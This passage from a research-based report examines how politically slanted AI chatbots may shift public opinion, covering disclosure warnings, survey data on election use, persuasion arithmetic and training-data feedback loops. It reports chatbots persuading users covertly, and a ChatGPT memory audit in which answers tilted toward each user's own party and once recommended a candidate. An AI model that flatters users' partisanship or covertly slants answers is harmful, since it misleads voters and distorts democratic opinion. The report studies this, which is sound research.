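with a 95% confidence interval of 16–40%. A milder warning reduced it by 23%. The true reduction may be somewhat larger. The researchers selected people because they had just expressed a mistaken belief, and some of them would have given a more moderate answer the second time without any conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 of the drop in both groups, the warning would have removed 0.34 out of 1.00, or 34%.

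Participants stayed interested despite the warnings. After the strongest one, they wrote more and argued back more, which fits the idea that they were defending their party against an opponent. This may be why the result differs from Fisher and colleagues' finding. Their participants worked out for themselves that a chatbot was biased, while participants in this study read in advance that it was biased against their own side.

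*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on warnings about a chatbot's instructions rather than its politics. Some participants saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a simple label had little effect. The statistical method pulls the estimates for separate issues toward one another, so the agreement across all 60 is weaker evidence than it appears, but the average result gives companies a reason to publish more than a label. Such a notice suits a model instructed to persuade, but a company has no instruction to disclose when the slant is a default.

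Users also seem to notice a hidden slant to some extent. In the eight-week experiment, participants whose chatbot argued about basic income rated their chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial reason for companies not to persuade users secretly. That reason is probably weaker when the slant is the chatbot's default, because users who have never seen a more balanced version have nothing to compare it with.

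### Informing and correcting

The experiment with warnings also shows that a chatbot can correct people. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely abandoned a mistaken belief, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, after three rounds of conversation. The strongest warning reduced this to 22.1%. Telling people that a chatbot is biased therefore makes them resist its accurate answers too, and a politician could use such a warning to protect a false claim.

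Chatbots have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations, more than they found for open persuasion about basic income. Potter and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the reduction lasted more than two months. This effect was more durable than most of the changes in political opinion, perhaps because conspiracy theories rest on specific claims that a chatbot can answer with evidence, while views on basic income depend partly on values.

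There is less evidence that people learn much about politics from ordinary use. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Most users felt it had helped them understand politics better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But people who already liked AI were more likely to report learning something, and users' impressions are a poor substitute for a test of what they knew before and after.

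Correction and slant can be hard to tell apart. One of the six beliefs that ChatGPT tried to correct was about the benefits of rent control. A chatbot that explains how rent caps affect the housing supply is informing people, but if it also calls rent control a bad policy, it is taking a side on a question of values. Either part of the answer could have changed a participant's mind, and a survey that measures only agreement can't distinguish between the two effects.

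## From changed minds to changed public opinion

Experiments show that a chatbot can change some people's minds about a subject they discuss with it. For a country's opinion to shift, enough people must receive slanted answers, and the effects of those answers must not fade or cancel each other out.

### Average, spread and agenda

Suppose everyone in a country rated rent control from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Public opinion on rent control is the distribution of those ratings. It has an average and a spread, and either can change without the other. In the invented country below, half the people are Democrats and half are Republicans, and the gap between the parties is a simple measure of spread.

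| What chatbots do | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | National average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Push everyone 1 point toward support | 71 | 31 | 51 | 40 |
| Push each party 1 point toward its own side | 71 | 29 | 50 | 42 |
| Pull each party 1 point toward the middle | 69 | 31 | 50 | 38 |

Someone who looked only at the national average would not notice the parties moving apart or together.

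Public opinion also includes an agenda, the subjects people have in mind when they judge a government or choose a candidate. Voters in two countries can hold identical views on rents and crime but vote differently because one group is thinking about rents and the other about crime. Chatbot users mostly choose their own subjects, but a model that mentioned immigration whenever someone asked about housing costs could lead people to connect the two for the first time.

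### How many people ask AI about elections

Estimates of how many Americans used AI for information about the 2026 midterm elections range from 8% to 40%. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, in which 8% were using chatbots for this purpose. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, gives 40% as the top of the range, citing the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

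Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Pew counted people who were using chatbots at the time, while AP-NORC also counted people who only intended to. AP-NORC asked about "AI", which some people probably took to include AI summaries in search results. Timing probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pew asked later, when more voters should have been looking up candidates.

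Broader questions produce higher figures. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that about 56% of American adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who did so at least occasionally. The 40% is plausible if it counts any election-related use, however brief. A question about plans gave a figure near the lower end. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

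Few people wanted chatbots to help them choose a candidate. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, of the October survey respondents who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere. Only 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, or about 3% of all adults. Using chatbots for election information was more common among people under 50 (11%) than among older people (4%). Older Americans vote at higher rates, so these users probably make up a smaller share of voters than of adults.

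Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*, reports that 15% of adults got news from them at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. But 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other sources.

AI summaries in search results reach far more people, including many who never chose to consult a chatbot. In February, 60% of adults told Pew that they read such summaries (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). By August, 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, notes that people may just be noticing them more. These surveys also don't show how many of the summaries concerned politics.

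In the United Kingdom, one in five adults, or more than 10 million people, reported using a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about elections in 2026. This figure is not comparable with Pew's 8% because the question included AI search. In China, 602 million people, more than four in ten of the population, were using generative AI at the end of 2025, but that figure does not measure how many of them ask about politics.

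### The arithmetic of a small push

If a share $p$ of the public receives slanted answers that move them by $e$ points on average, the national average moves by $p\times e$. Velez and colleagues found an effect of roughly 1 point from eight weeks of hidden argument and roughly 21 points from one openly persuasive conversation. A 1-point effect would move the national average by 0.21 points if it reached 21% of adults, and a 21-point effect would do the same if it reached 1%.

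Reaching 0.21 points through the larger effect would require someone to draw more than 2.5 million American adults into a persuasive conversation, while reaching it through the smaller effect might require only a slight default slant in a popular product.

The table illustrates how the result depends on the assumptions and is not a forecast. Each row after the first changes the first row's assumptions.

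| Assumption | Calculation | Shift in the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 21% of adults receive a 1-point push | 0.21 × 1 | 0.21 |
| Pew's 8% receive it instead | 0.08 × 1 | 0.08 |
| 60% of recipients move one way and 40% the other | 0.21 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 0.04 |
| 40% of the effect lasts until election day | 0.21 × 0.4 | 0.08 |
| The chatbot replaces a source with a 0.7-point push in the same direction | 0.21 × (1 − 0.7) | 0.06 |
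| The previous three rows all apply | 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.005 |
| A new 1-point push arrives every month, and 40% of the total survives each month | 0.21 ÷ (1 − 0.4) | 0.35 |

The 40% figure for lasting effects is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured a month after a single conversation. The last row assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, but effects did not build up this way in the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues.

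Experiments often compare a chatbot with no political argument at all. Outside an experiment, a person who doesn't ask a chatbot about rents may read an article or ask a friend, and either of those can be slanted too. The chatbot's effect on public opinion therefore depends on the difference between its slant and that of whatever it replaces.

A shift of 0.21 points is about as large as DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate of the national effect of Fox News in 2000. If 0.21% of voters switch sides in a two-candidate race, the margin changes by 0.42 points, which is enough to decide a close election. About six million people voted in Florida in 2000. Even the table's smallest shift, 0.005 points, would have moved about 300 of them and changed the margin by about 600 votes, more than the 537 by which Bush won the state. Almost any influence could have decided a race that close, so the example is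 not evidence that chatbots are especially powerful. Opinions about well-known candidates are also harder to change than opinions about basic income, so a 1-point effect on votes may be an overestimate.

On most policies, a fifth of a point would make no practical difference. It would matter more if the same slant affected dozens of issues for years, or a ballot measure that few voters had thought about before looking it up.

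### Answers that follow the user's party

These calculations depend heavily on whether everyone gets the same slant. The Princeton group tested this in the last four days before the midterms by studying people's own ChatGPT accounts. Most audits leave out a user's earlier conversations, which ChatGPT's memory feature draws on.

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this information with ChatGPT. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most.

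Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers under the same setting. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

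With ChatGPT's memory on, its answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

In two examples from the audit, memory had opposite effects on the balance of the answers. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory removed a Democratic slant. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, memory moved the rating from 0 to −3, and the answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Both changes are far larger than the average, so neither example is typical.

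This is better evidence about what users receive than an audit with an invented profile, but the researchers call it preliminary. The people willing to install such an extension may not be typical, and the judges were language models. A constant lean in a judge matters little, though, because the audit compares answers to the same person. The audit probably understates the total adaptation, because political scientists chose the questions, so participants could not reveal their politics through their own wording, and because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The 0.10 describes the ratings of answers, and the audit did not measure any effect on people's opinions.

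The effect on public opinion depends on how much of the slant everyone shares. Let the push on user $i$ be

$$s + a z_i,$$

where $s$ is the common slant, $a$ is the strength of the adaptation, and $z_i$ is +1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat. With equal numbers of each, the adaptation cancels in the average, which moves by $s$, while the gap between the parties grows by $2a$. The cancellation is incomplete if one party's supporters use chatbots more. If 60% of users were Democrats, users' average would move by $s - 0.2a$.

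The formula assumes that agreeing with people pushes them further in the direction they already lean. Adaptation may instead mainly remove a push in the other direction. If a default answer would have moved a Republican slightly to the left, an adapted one might leave their opinion unchanged. The parties would then be further apart than with default answers, but no further apart than before.

### Similar answers and a narrower range of opinion

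The opposite worry is that millions of people who consult a few similar models will end up thinking alike. The market is concentrated. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of American adults used a chatbot in February 2026 and 44% used ChatGPT, so about nine in ten chatbot users used ChatGPT.

The best-known evidence of narrowing concerns fiction. In an experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative than those of writers who worked alone, but the stories were also more alike. Political arguments could become more alike too if thousands of people ask a model for the case against rent control and receive the same four points. But people can share arguments and still disagree about which matters most, so this would not necessarily narrow their opinions.

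A narrower range of opinion is welcome on some questions. If chatbots led more people to accept that humans cause climate change, the range would shrink because fewer people were mistaken. On questions of value, the drawback is that minority positions become harder to find. For example, a model that always presents the main case for rent caps and the main case for a free market leaves out the view of a tenant who wants public housing instead.

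Polarisation and uniformity can also occur together. The Princeton audit is consistent with this, since memory changed the slant of answers without much changing their sources. Democrats and Republicans might therefore learn from the same articles but take different points from them. Both would miss whatever those articles left out.

### Model-written text in the next corpus

People publish what chatbots write for them, and crawlers collect it. Some of this text is openly AI-written, such as Grokipedia. Elbouanani and colleagues showed that further training on Grokipedia can change how a model responds to political arguments. Much of the rest is unlabeled. A student's essay that repeats Chinese state wording from a chatbot, for example, has no visible link to the government.

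Quality filters may strengthen this loop. The Olmo team, for example, included chatbot conversations among the examples of good text it used to train its filter. If model-written pages score well as a result, they will make up a larger share of the training data than of the web.

The loop does not have to make a slant grow. Let $h$ be the slant of human-written text, $m$ the share of the corpus that models wrote, and $k$ the factor by which a model exaggerates or reduces the slant it learned. If every generation trains on the previous one's output in these proportions, the slant of the corpus settles at

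$$b=\frac{(1-m)h}{1-mk}, \quad \text{provided } mk<1.$$

With $m=0.3$ and $k=1$, the slant settles at $h$, so faithful copying adds nothing. With $k=1.5$, it settles at about $1.27h$, and with $k=0.5$, at about $0.82h$. Ceron and colleagues found that post-training mostly strengthened Olmo 3's leanings, which suggests that $k$ is above 1 for that model. A model successfully trained to be even-handed would have a $k$ below 1, and its output would slightly dilute the slant of later corpora. The formula holds $h$ fixed, but people who absorb a model's views may also write them down, which would add a slower feedback loop through human authors.

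Rare views may disappear before the average view changes much. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the least common parts of the original data first. Keeping some of the original human text in each round made the damage much smaller. A complete collapse is unlikely because developers still have their older web crawls, but those crawls contain no human writing on disputes that arose after they were collected.

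### What nobody has measured across a population

No study has yet measured whether slanted models have changed a country's average opinion, widened its political divide or narrowed its range of views. No one has measured how much of the slant in current corpora comes from earlier models, either. Researchers are still studying the answers people receive. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports that the leaders of an MIT project on chatbots and elections thought it too early for firm conclusions about systemic bias. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe a meeting of researchers days before the midterms and write that fundamental questions remain about the technology's reliability and effectiveness.

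DellaVigna and Kaplan could study Fox News because cable companies introduced it in some towns before others. A new version of ChatGPT reaches nearly every town at once, so there is no similar group of towns without it. Comparing users with non-users does not solve this, because the two groups differ in age and in many other ways.

Ordinary polls are also too small to detect a shift of 0.21 percentage points. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is split about evenly, a pollster would need random samples of nearly 900,000 people both before and after the shift to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even then, the polls could not show that chatbots caused the shift.

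An AI company could run a much smaller test. It could randomly assign consenting users to a model with its usual slant or a version with more balanced answers, then survey both groups months later. The effect to detect among users would be the full 1 point instead of 0.21, so the test would need about 39,000 people in each group. With a larger sample, the company could also compare changes in the parties' averages to see whether the usual version had moved the parties apart.
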